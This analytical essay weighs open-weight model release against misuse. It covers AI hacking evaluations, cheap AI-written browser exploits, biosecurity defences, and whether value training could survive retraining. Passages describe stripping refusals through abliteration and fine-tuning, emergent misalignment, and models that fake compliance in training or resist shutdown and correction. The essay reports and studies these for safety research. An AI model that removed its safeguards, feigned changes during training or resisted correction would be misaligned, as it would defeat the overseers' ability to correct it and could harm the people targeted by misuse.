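The clearest test of the buffer so far concerns hacking. AISI built a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, called "The Last Ones". An intruder who already has access to the network must complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second. If open-weight models trail closed models by four to seven months, the first to match Mythos Preview would arrive between August and November 2026.

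Kimi K3 completed the attack slightly sooner than that. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports ten attempts by the model in July, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. It finished all 32 steps once and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2. The best closed models averaged step 28.5 and by then completed the attack in six or seven attempts out of ten.

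So an open-weight developer took about three and a half months to reproduce the feat, but had not reproduced the reliability. Low reliability may not deter a patient attacker. If each attempt had an independent one-in-ten chance, ten attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success. But the simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a real network, the first few failures might alert the staff and end the attack. UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once somebody has got it inside. Many clinics, schools and local councils probably have networks like that.

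GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai published on 25 August (noze, *GLM-5.3*), got closer to Mythos Preview on another test. Anthropic compared the two models on known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 turned the flaws into complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Kimi K3 had never taken full control of a target on the same flaws. By this measure, the buffer lasted between four and five months.

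Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so relying heavily on its figures alone would be unwise. Other testers agree that GLM-5.3 is a large step up from GLM-5.2. It completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, whereas GLM-5.2 had completed none. But they don't all agree that it has caught up with Mythos Preview. Epoch AI estimates a lag of six to seven months, which would put GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview came out. Epoch AI had earlier found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability, which would help explain why an open-weight model could match it on one test but not on a broader set.

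The forecast of August to November was therefore about right for writing attacks on known flaws, but slightly late for the first success against the simulated network. Open-weight models may take longer to match Mythos Preview in every area. Closed models have also improved since then. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten multi-stage scenarios in a similar but not identical assessment by Irregular.

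### Four months to fix old flaws, and days to fix new ones

Defenders used the buffer to look for years-old software flaws. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had early access to Mythos Preview. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months. For years Mozilla had hoped only to make attacks on Firefox so expensive that few could afford them, but in *The zero-days are numbered* it declared that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively."

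Browser makers are unusually well prepared for this work. They employ security engineers, control their own code and can update most users automatically. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak tried to help other organisations prepare by giving them access to strong closed models. The blogger jyn thinks these programmes did a lot of good but that their head start is over. In jyn's view, almost anyone with some savings can now run GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of the model, day and night against one target after another.

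Repairing old flaws is only part of the problem, because a fix protects people only once they install it, and it also shows attackers where the flaw was. Users then have to update before attackers exploit it. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after shipping a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. But Firefox is open source, so anyone can read the changed code, sometimes before the new version is ready.

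In October 2026 Epoch AI reported using GLM-5.3 to turn fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped into working attacks for six Firefox releases. Each attack required one click from the user and cost roughly $1,000. Even a user who installed every update on the day it came out would have been vulnerable.

Anthropic's researchers did something similar with GLM-5.3-Flash and two flaws that were already public, including a recent one in Chrome. Kumari reports that the model combined them into a working attack for $20.40, after eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of a person's attention.

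Most organisations install fixes far more slowly than that. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days after a patch became available to repair half of the serious flaws that criminals were known to be using, and roughly 8% remained open after a year. Fifty-five days is well within a lag of four to seven months, but far longer than eight hours. The open-weight lag gives software makers a chance to find old flaws first, but once a capable model is public, the hospital's safety depends on how fast it can install each new fix.

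The slowest defenders matter as much as the average one. If 10,000 organisations have a flaw and 8% have not fixed it after a year, an extortionist can still attack 800 of them. WannaCry, a self-spreading program that locked files for ransom, began using a Windows flaw 59 days after Microsoft patched it in March 2017. It disrupted at least a third of England's National Health Service trusts, the bodies that run its hospitals. Some flaws last much longer. In 2022 the US Cyber Safety Review Board expected vulnerable copies of Log4j, a small component built into a vast number of programs, to remain in use for perhaps a decade or more.

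This is a serious objection to relying on patches, but less so to resilience as a whole. A hospital scanner that nobody can update can still sit on a separate part of the network, where malware on the office computers can't reach it. Offline backups help even when an attack uses a previously undiscovered flaw. Many hospitals have had decades to adopt these measures, which suggests the obstacle is mostly money and attention. A few extra months of warning won't remove it unless somebody uses that time to fund the work.

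### When defenders need the public model

So far, the buffer has meant the time before attackers get a capability. But many defenders don't have access to the closed models either, so releasing the weights gives them the capability too. The companies that signed the July 2026 letter against restrictions relied on this argument, and their best example is that month's attack on Hugging Face.

Baptista and Chen report that Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, after closed models' safeguards blocked its investigation. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 only the month before. Running an open-weight model privately also suits such investigations, because the material may include passwords and customers' files.

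Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, thinks the lesson applies generally and that a system which stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, according to The Next Web. He points out that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware crew can. Hugging Face is a poor guide to what hospitals can do, because many of its staff run language models for a living and could put a new one to work in the middle of an emergency. A hospital with three IT staff would have to wait for a security company to build a product around the model, then find the budget for it.

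The episode does show that safeguards on closed models can block defenders during an attack, and that an open-weight model can do the work instead. If a rule had kept new open-weight models private for six months, Hugging Face would have had to use an older one. Developers of closed models could solve much of this problem by approving defenders in advance and giving them a version that doesn't block security work. That would help known companies that had applied before an attack, but it would do little for a small foreign hospital unknown to American companies, or for one whose government had lost access to American models.

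The episode also does not settle whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given release. Defenders need a model that can read logs and recognise malicious code, and GLM-5.2 evidently could, though it had got only about a third of the way through AISI's simulated attack. For now, then, a model can be quite useful to investigators before it can carry out a long intrusion alone. If that remains true, a developer could publish models that cannot yet do this and give stronger ones to approved defenders first, as Z.ai briefly did with GLM-5.3.

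### The same comparison for biology

Nobody has published a careful estimate of how far open-weight models trail in the skills that matter for biological weapons, and AISI warns against using its hacking figure for other skills, so the lag in general ability has to serve as a rough substitute. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model gave novices meaningful help with biological threats. Open-weight models matched GPT-5's score for general ability in April 2026, which suggests the world had about eight months to prepare.

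The eight-month figure could easily be wrong. A developer that removed biology from the training data might match GPT-5 overall but fall well short of it in biology. OpenAI was acting as a precaution, so the danger may not have existed in August 2025, and the laboratory trial with novices that summer found at most a modest benefit from the models of the time. Still, eight months is a reasonable period to measure the main defences against.

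One defense is to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Laboratories send a genetic sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it to them. A company that screens compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to do this, says they account for about 80% of the world's capacity. Most countries don't legally require screening, so a customer who wants to avoid it can look for a company that doesn't screen.

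Even companies that screen orders can miss dangerous ones. In a test that the FBI knew about, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. Screening software can improve quickly once somebody finds a weakness. A team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* in October 2025 that screening programs had missed many toxin genes that AI had redesigned. After their makers updated them, the programs caught about 97% of the sequences judged most likely to work.

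Rules have changed more slowly than software. In 2024 the Biden administration told federally funded scientists to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that policy within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Getting every supplier to take part is the slow part of this defence, but a country could do it before the next capable model appears, without knowing anything about that model.

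Many countries test sewage to detect disease, and the American programme covers well over 100 million people. Most of this testing looks for pathogens that officials have chosen in advance, such as influenza or polio, so it might miss an engineered one. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample could reveal a new pathogen, but programmes that do this are still small. Expanding them would take years of building laboratories and training staff.

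Vaccines differ from both because work on a specific one can't start until an outbreak has begun and somebody has identified the pathogen, so the open-weight lag doesn't help directly. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 on 11 January 2020. The first volunteer in an American trial received a vaccine 65 days later, and Britain gave the first Pfizer dose outside a trial 332 days after the genome was published. That was by far the fastest development of a vaccine for a new disease. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international foundation that funds vaccines, wants to cut the time to 100 days.

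Even 100 days would be too long without other measures. If cases of a disease doubled every five days and nothing slowed its spread, 100 cases would double 20 times in that period, to more than 100 million. Real outbreaks slow down as people stay at home or recover, but some people have to keep working to supply water and electricity and care for the sick.

Protective equipment works for those people, even against an airborne pathogen that nobody has identified. In early 2020 the US national stockpile held about 12 million N95 respirators, the close-fitting masks that filter out small particles. The health department thought a severe pandemic might require 3.5 billion in a year, so the stockpile could have covered about a third of 1%. By January 2022, after almost two years of emergency spending, it held some 750 million, and the government then gave away 400 million of them. Reusable respirators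 last much longer and cost far less over time, so a government could buy them once for its essential workers and store them.

### Attacks too fast for any defence

The biologist Kevin Esvelt, who took part in the DNA test at MIT, doubts that defences of this sort could be enough by themselves. *Delay, Detect, Defend*, his 2022 paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, describes two kinds of deliberate pandemic that would defeat the usual response. A "wildfire" pandemic spreads so fast that essential workers fall ill or refuse to come in, and supplies of food and power fail before anyone has a vaccine. A "stealth" pandemic infects much of the population before causing noticeable illness, so nobody knows to respond.

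Esvelt still puts a great deal of faith in resilience. He wants reliable detection of any spreading pathogen and good protective equipment for all essential workers. But he lists delay before both. He wants to stop more people from gaining the ability to cause a pandemic while those defences are built, through measures that include universal DNA screening and restraint in publishing dangerous findings. He treats controlling release and building resilience as parts of one plan because the defences don't exist yet.

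Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that delay is the least dependable part of that plan, because it fails as soon as one developer or scientist publishes, while a stock of respirators also protects people from natural pandemics and stays useful whatever a company in another country does. That is a good reason to buy respirators, but a weak reason to publish a model that could help somebody cause a pandemic before the respirators arrive. A developer deciding whether to release a model this year has to base the decision on the defenses the government has already built, even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about what it should build.

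The disagreement is much narrower for hacking. Stealing files or locking a network harms one organisation at a time, and people can usually restore what they lost. Some attacks could be worse, such as one that damaged a country's power stations or spread to every unpatched machine in a few hours, as WannaCry nearly did before a researcher found a way to stop it. Operators of power grids and water systems often run decades-old equipment that they can't shut down whenever a fix appears. The few months between a closed model and a comparable open one give them time to disconnect the most dangerous machines from the internet and practise running them by hand, but not to replace them.

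## Whether training for good values instead of obedience would help

Governments can't count on every developer to hold back a dangerous model, and many defences against an engineered pandemic don't exist yet. Some critics of leaving misuse to governance conclude that alignment researchers should stop aiming for obedience. They argue that if a model cared about the people its operator wanted to hurt, it would not help the operator, even when no company or police force was watching.

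### The case against obedience

Obedience is not enough because the people who control AIs want incompatible things. Some critics therefore want AI to follow values that a society has chosen democratically. They also object to perfecting obedience first and adding society's values later, because people with obedient AI would gain power from it and might obstruct the second step.

Michele Campolo makes a narrower argument in *Criticism of the main framework in AI alignment* (2022). Campolo accepts that research on controlling AI makes a catastrophe from uncontrolled AI less likely, but argues that the same research makes it easier to build AI that does what its designers want, and some designers will want terrible things. Campolo doesn't claim that the second effect is larger. The more likely someone thinks malicious people are to cause a disaster, compared with uncontrolled AI, the more seriously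 they should take the argument.

Campolo proposes AI that thinks independently, forming its own values as it learns about the world and criticising those values as people do. Criminals could not simply give it orders. They might look for one that shared their aims, but Campolo replies that they would more likely use an obedient AI. That is probably right, but it limits how much the proposal can reduce misuse, because criminals will have that option as long as somebody publishes an obedient model.

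Seth Herd, who had argued that obedience was the easier target, examined its weaknesses in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025). An obedient AI is only as safe as its instructions, which may be foolish or malicious, and the danger grows as more people control such systems. Herd would still probably choose obedience for the first AGI, but objects that nobody should be building one yet. Developers could order an obedient AGI to be honest about itself, then use it to learn how to give its successors good values.

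A commenter on Herd's essay wanted AI to be trained for good values sooner. The commenter argued that refusal training instils reflexes, which can't cover all the ways people will find to ask a capable AI for harmful things. In the commenter's view, the AI will have to weigh the consequences for other people, which it can only do well if it understands human values and applies them.

These are serious arguments about how developers should train a model to behave, but they don't show that it will keep behaving that way once a malicious operator has the weights.

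### Values are in the weights too

A model's values are tendencies to act in certain ways across many situations. Like refusals, these tendencies depend on the weights, so anyone who has the weights can change them.

Suppose one company releases an obedient model trained to refuse harmful requests, and another releases a model trained to care about hospital patients. An extortionist who targets hospitals would have to retrain either model before it would help him. The second model offers more protection only if it takes more effort to retrain. If both take about the same effort, open release weakens both approaches and gives no reason to prefer training for good values.

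In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) used the same method to make open-weight models either deeply caring or malevolent. They fine-tuned three popular models to take on 11 personas in all, with little or no effect on the models' general abilities. These personas withstood hostile prompts better than personas created by written instructions alone, so a malevolent persona can be more than superficial. But nobody had tried to make the original models' values permanent, so the experiment doesn't show how hard it would be to undo training designed to do so.

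Good values might be more durable than refusals. The usual way to make an "abliterated" model is to find and remove an internal pattern associated with refusing, and a broad concern for other people may not depend on a single pattern. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports a training method whose effect on harmful answers largely survived this removal, but notes that attacks designed for the method might still defeat it. *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for policymakers, describes shaping a model's behaviour earlier in its training as more promising, since this could make good behaviour harder to remove.

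### Teaching values during pretraining

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of general text. Developers usually add refusals and a helpful manner afterwards, in post-training. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) found that reversing post-training was easier than doing it, and that models trained in the opposite direction quickly returned towards their pretraining behaviour. If that holds generally, a model that learned good values in pretraining would return towards those values when its post-training was reversed.

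Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether pretraining could supply such values. They compared models of 6.9 billion weights, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, they added synthetic articles, stories and other documents about AI systems that faced a temptation and behaved well, which made up about 1% of its training text. For another, they added a similar quantity of documents about AI behaving badly, and for a third, they removed most discussion of AI.

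They then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions. The misaligned action usually offered some advantage, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios but not the other 1,503. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Other scenarios |
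|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The benefit lasted through post-training. When the researchers prompted the finished models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. They also fine-tuned the models on about 1.9 million harmless conversations of Python programming and multiple-choice questions. The models' scores stayed roughly the same, so a company that adapts such a model for its own work might not damage its values by accident.

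But when Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on subtly bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, all of them became broadly misaligned, and no version of pretraining gave consistent protection. One model had been pretrained on text about well-behaved AI and then fine-tuned on risky financial advice. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, it recommended absolute censorship.

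The method also works late in training, which helps both developers and anyone who wants to reverse their work. Adding the good documents in a final stage of one billion tokens reduced misaligned choices to 15.2% after post-training, nearly as low as adding them throughout. Before post-training, documents about misaligned AI made models choose misaligned actions more often. A full training run cost about $35,000, so the final stage would cost under $100 in computing if cost is proportional to the number of tokens. Generating a billion tokens of documents cost about $500. A frontier model would cost far more to retrain, but one person could do it and share the result. The researchers note that any technique for shaping a model's values could align it with those of a malicious person.

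The scenarios also mostly concerned deception and power-seeking by AI. A model could do well on them and still write ransomware for a user who asks for it, so the drop from 45% to 9% is weak evidence about misuse.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, came closer to testing resistance to a malicious user. They split the pretraining text into short passages and labeled each one "safe" or "unsafe" at the end, so that the model would learn to judge its own writing and stop when it became dangerous. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model resisted harmful fine-tuning better than an ordinary safety-trained model did. In a smaller, artificial setting involving invented drugs, a model trained this way gave harmful answers in 2.2% of tests after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 43.2% for a model trained with the harmful text only removed.

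These results are encouraging for a company that offers fine-tuning as a service. The researchers assumed an attacker who could submit training examples but had no access to the weights. Someone running a downloaded copy could stop the model from producing the verdicts, or train it to call everything safe.

*Safety Pretraining* (2025) also combined several changes to the training text, and its best model still gave harmful answers to 20% of attacks after harmless fine-tuning on mathematics. The critics can fairly say that training values early makes them more likely to survive accidental damage, but not yet that it protects them from a determined attacker.

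### When narrow training changes a model broadly

The misalignment that spread from bad financial advice to politics is an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour in unrelated areas. Betley and colleagues first demonstrated it in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model, to write insecure code. When they asked it about other subjects, its answers sometimes expressed a willingness to harm people or a wish to take over the world, though the training examples contained nothing of the kind.

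The size of the effect depended heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that misaligned answers made up 20% of responses to eight questions the original team had picked for interesting results, but only 6% of responses to 48 questions chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models, using 240 unfinished sentences that didn't invite a harmful ending. To isolate the effect of the insecure code, they compared each model with a copy fine-tuned on secure code.

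GPT-4o again became misaligned. Among the open-weight models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion weights, did so in both training runs. Three others changed in only one run. Models that started out better aligned tended to deteriorate more, with a correlation of −0.60. This may only mean that those models are more sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind, but it doesn't support the hope that better values are harder to train away.

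Other training material can have a stronger effect than code. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Shifting the model's internal activity towards honesty, using a pattern taken from the original model, roughly halved that rate. So some of the original disposition may remain after such training, though a malicious operator has no reason to restore it.

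Emergent misalignment could also be a nuisance to criminals. An extortionist may want a model that deceives a hospital, but a broadly misaligned model may deceive him too. He can probably avoid this by stopping the training early. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and found that models had learned an average of 93% of the task before the wider misalignment appeared. He also may not need to change the model's character much, since *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes broad misalignment from a model becoming less likely to refuse requests, and he needs only the second.

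That paper also notes that researchers still disagree about why narrow training spreads so widely, and that the measured rates depend substantially on the choice of judge. The experiments are good evidence that modest fine-tuning can change a model's values as well as its refusals, but they don't show that the two are equally easy to change on purpose. To find out, researchers would have to give the same attacker the same budget against two equally capable models, one with ordinary refusals and one with values taught from the start.

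### Closed models and unaltered copies

The critics' case is strongest for closed models, because customers can't retrain them freely. Anthropic already aims at more than obedience. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character it wants its models to have, the company expresses the hope that their makers can help them "embody the best in humanity". In May 2026 Anthropic reported that training on documents about the constitution, or on stories of AI behaving admirably, improved alignment, and that the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models given identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which description of their intended behaviour they had been trained on beforehand.

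A developer that keeps the weights can build on results like these, watch how the model behaves and retrain it if the values turn out badly. Herd's commenter also suggested giving a model a way to report a worrying request to the company hosting it, but this would be useless if the extortionist ran the model on their own computer. So there may be good reasons to give models values of their own when the weights stay closed, but releasing weights openly is not a reason to do it.

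Good values could also help with open-weight models that people never alter. Most operators probably use the model as downloaded, and some who consider a crime will give up if the model won't help. Suppose 180 of the 200 people who attempt a mass-casualty attack each year use an unaltered model, and its values stop all of them. If each of the other 20 has a 2% chance of success, governance would have to stop 97.5% of their attempts instead of 99.75%. This is too optimistic if the 20 who retrain the model are also the most competent attackers, which seems likely. Ordinary refusals would also stop many of the 180, so good values help only by stopping additional people.

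Training for good values might help most with requests that look harmless one at a time, because a model that considers the likely consequences could notice harm that a model trained simply to refuse would miss. It would also make mistakes. Closed models' safeguards blocked Hugging Face while it was investigating an attack, and a model with firm views about hacking might likewise refuse to help a hospital's security staff. The staff could retrain their copy of an open-weight model to remove those refusals, but an extortionist could do the same.

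### A model that resists being altered

Good values would stop a determined operator only if the model kept them when the operator tried to train them out. But developers also correct a model's mistakes by training it, so they couldn't repair flawed values in a model whose values nobody could change.

The ability to repair a model's values may matter a great deal. *Safe AI and moral AI* points out that an AI can faithfully follow moral rules that belong to a popular but false theory. A developer might also choose sound rules but fail to teach them properly. Researchers call an AI corrigible if people can stop it and change it when they discover such an error. Tice and colleagues include corrigibility in their idea of good behaviour. In one of their scenarios, the aligned choice is to give a successor the developer's goals even if the model's own preferences disappear. A model that learned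 this lesson well would not object when someone changed it, and it could not know if that person was an extortionist.

A developer might try to make the model accept changes only from authorised people. Herd doubts that anyone has a good way for an AI to recognise whom it should obey, and the problem is harder when an impostor controls everything the model sees. In any case, ordinary fine-tuning doesn't require the model's consent.

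The conflict is less severe if only the published file is resistant to retraining. A developer could keep an ordinary version that it can still correct and publish a hardened one that takes a great deal of computing to retrain. Users could not easily fix flaws in the hardened version, so a hospital that found one would have to wait for the developer to publish a replacement.

A model that protected its values would be far more worrying. It might recognise that it was in training and pretend to have changed, then return to its old behaviour later. That could frustrate an extortionist, but it would also leave the developer unable to tell whether any correction had worked. An obedient model could also resist correction. Herd worries that an AGI trained to carry out its latest instruction would resist shutdown, because shutting down would prevent it from finishing. He suggests ranking a willingness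 to stop and to accept new orders above the task itself, though he admits this feels like a clumsy hack. Training an AI to defend its values would deliberately create the kind of resistance he is trying to prevent.

### Obedient AI in defenders' hands

Supporters of obedience can also point out that banks, hospitals and governments would have obedient AI too, usually with more computing power and newer models than criminals have. A researcher commenting on Andrew Dickson's *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* (2025) argues that the world is better off if some developers, preferably the more powerful ones, have models they control, even when others release models without safeguards. The controlled models can help defend against the rest.

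Using more computing than attackers works best where additional computing keeps producing better results. A government that can run 10,000 copies of a model can search far more software for flaws than a gang that can afford ten. Even with the published weights, the gang still lacks the computers to run more copies. Obedience also matters because defenders sometimes need a model to write an attack to test a repair, and can't wait while it assesses whether they deserve help.

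Another commenter identified the main limit, which is that someone who wants clear instructions for a dangerous weapon, and some help when his laboratory work goes wrong, needs very little computing. The government's 10,000 copies don't make those instructions less useful to him. The copies might help the government design a vaccine or look for suspicious purchases, but it still has to manufacture the vaccine and find the buyer. Defenders also lose their advantage if they can't get the newer models or can't install a patch before an attacker uses the flaw. The argument that defenders can run more copies is therefore a fairly good reply to worries about hacking against well-run organisations, but a poor one to worries about pathogens.

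### Operators who take no precautions

Dickson's essay also challenges the technical half of the division of labour. He observes that most research on keeping AI under control assumes an operator who wants to control it and will take at least basic precautions. That assumption will be false for some operators once the weights are public.

Dickson's example is ChaosGPT. In April 2023 an anonymous developer told an early program for running AI agents to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality. It did no serious damage, but Dickson concludes that if a use of AI agents is possible, somebody will probably try it, however reckless it is. Such a person might lose control of a far more capable model, which might then cause harm they didn't intend.

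In August 2024 Dickson asked several leading researchers why they weren't more worried about this. Most expected dangerous behaviour to appear first in the leading companies' closed models, which would give the world time to stop the release of similar open ones. He doubts that the companies would report it promptly, that researchers would agree on what counted as dangerous, or that every other developer would then stop publishing. His essay predates DeepSeek's policy, which lists loss of human control as one reason to keep a model's weights private.

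A warning from closed models could also come too late for weights that are already public. One of Dickson's commenters gives the example of Llama 3 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. By February 2025, people could cheaply train it to reason through problems at length with about 1,000 examples, which nobody could have done when it was released. A developer's tests before release can't fully cover abilities that others later learn to draw out.

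The researcher who replied to Dickson said that researchers working on safety techniques have to assume a developer who wants to use them, since nobody else would. That is a reasonable way to choose a research project, but even successful techniques won't protect anyone from operators who ignore them. An operator can also cause harm without being reckless. Schreiber and Goldstein imagine a defence ministry that fine-tunes a model to refuse less often and ends up with one that deceives its users and sabotages their systems. A published model with good values might prevent some of these accidents, if its operators didn't change those values.
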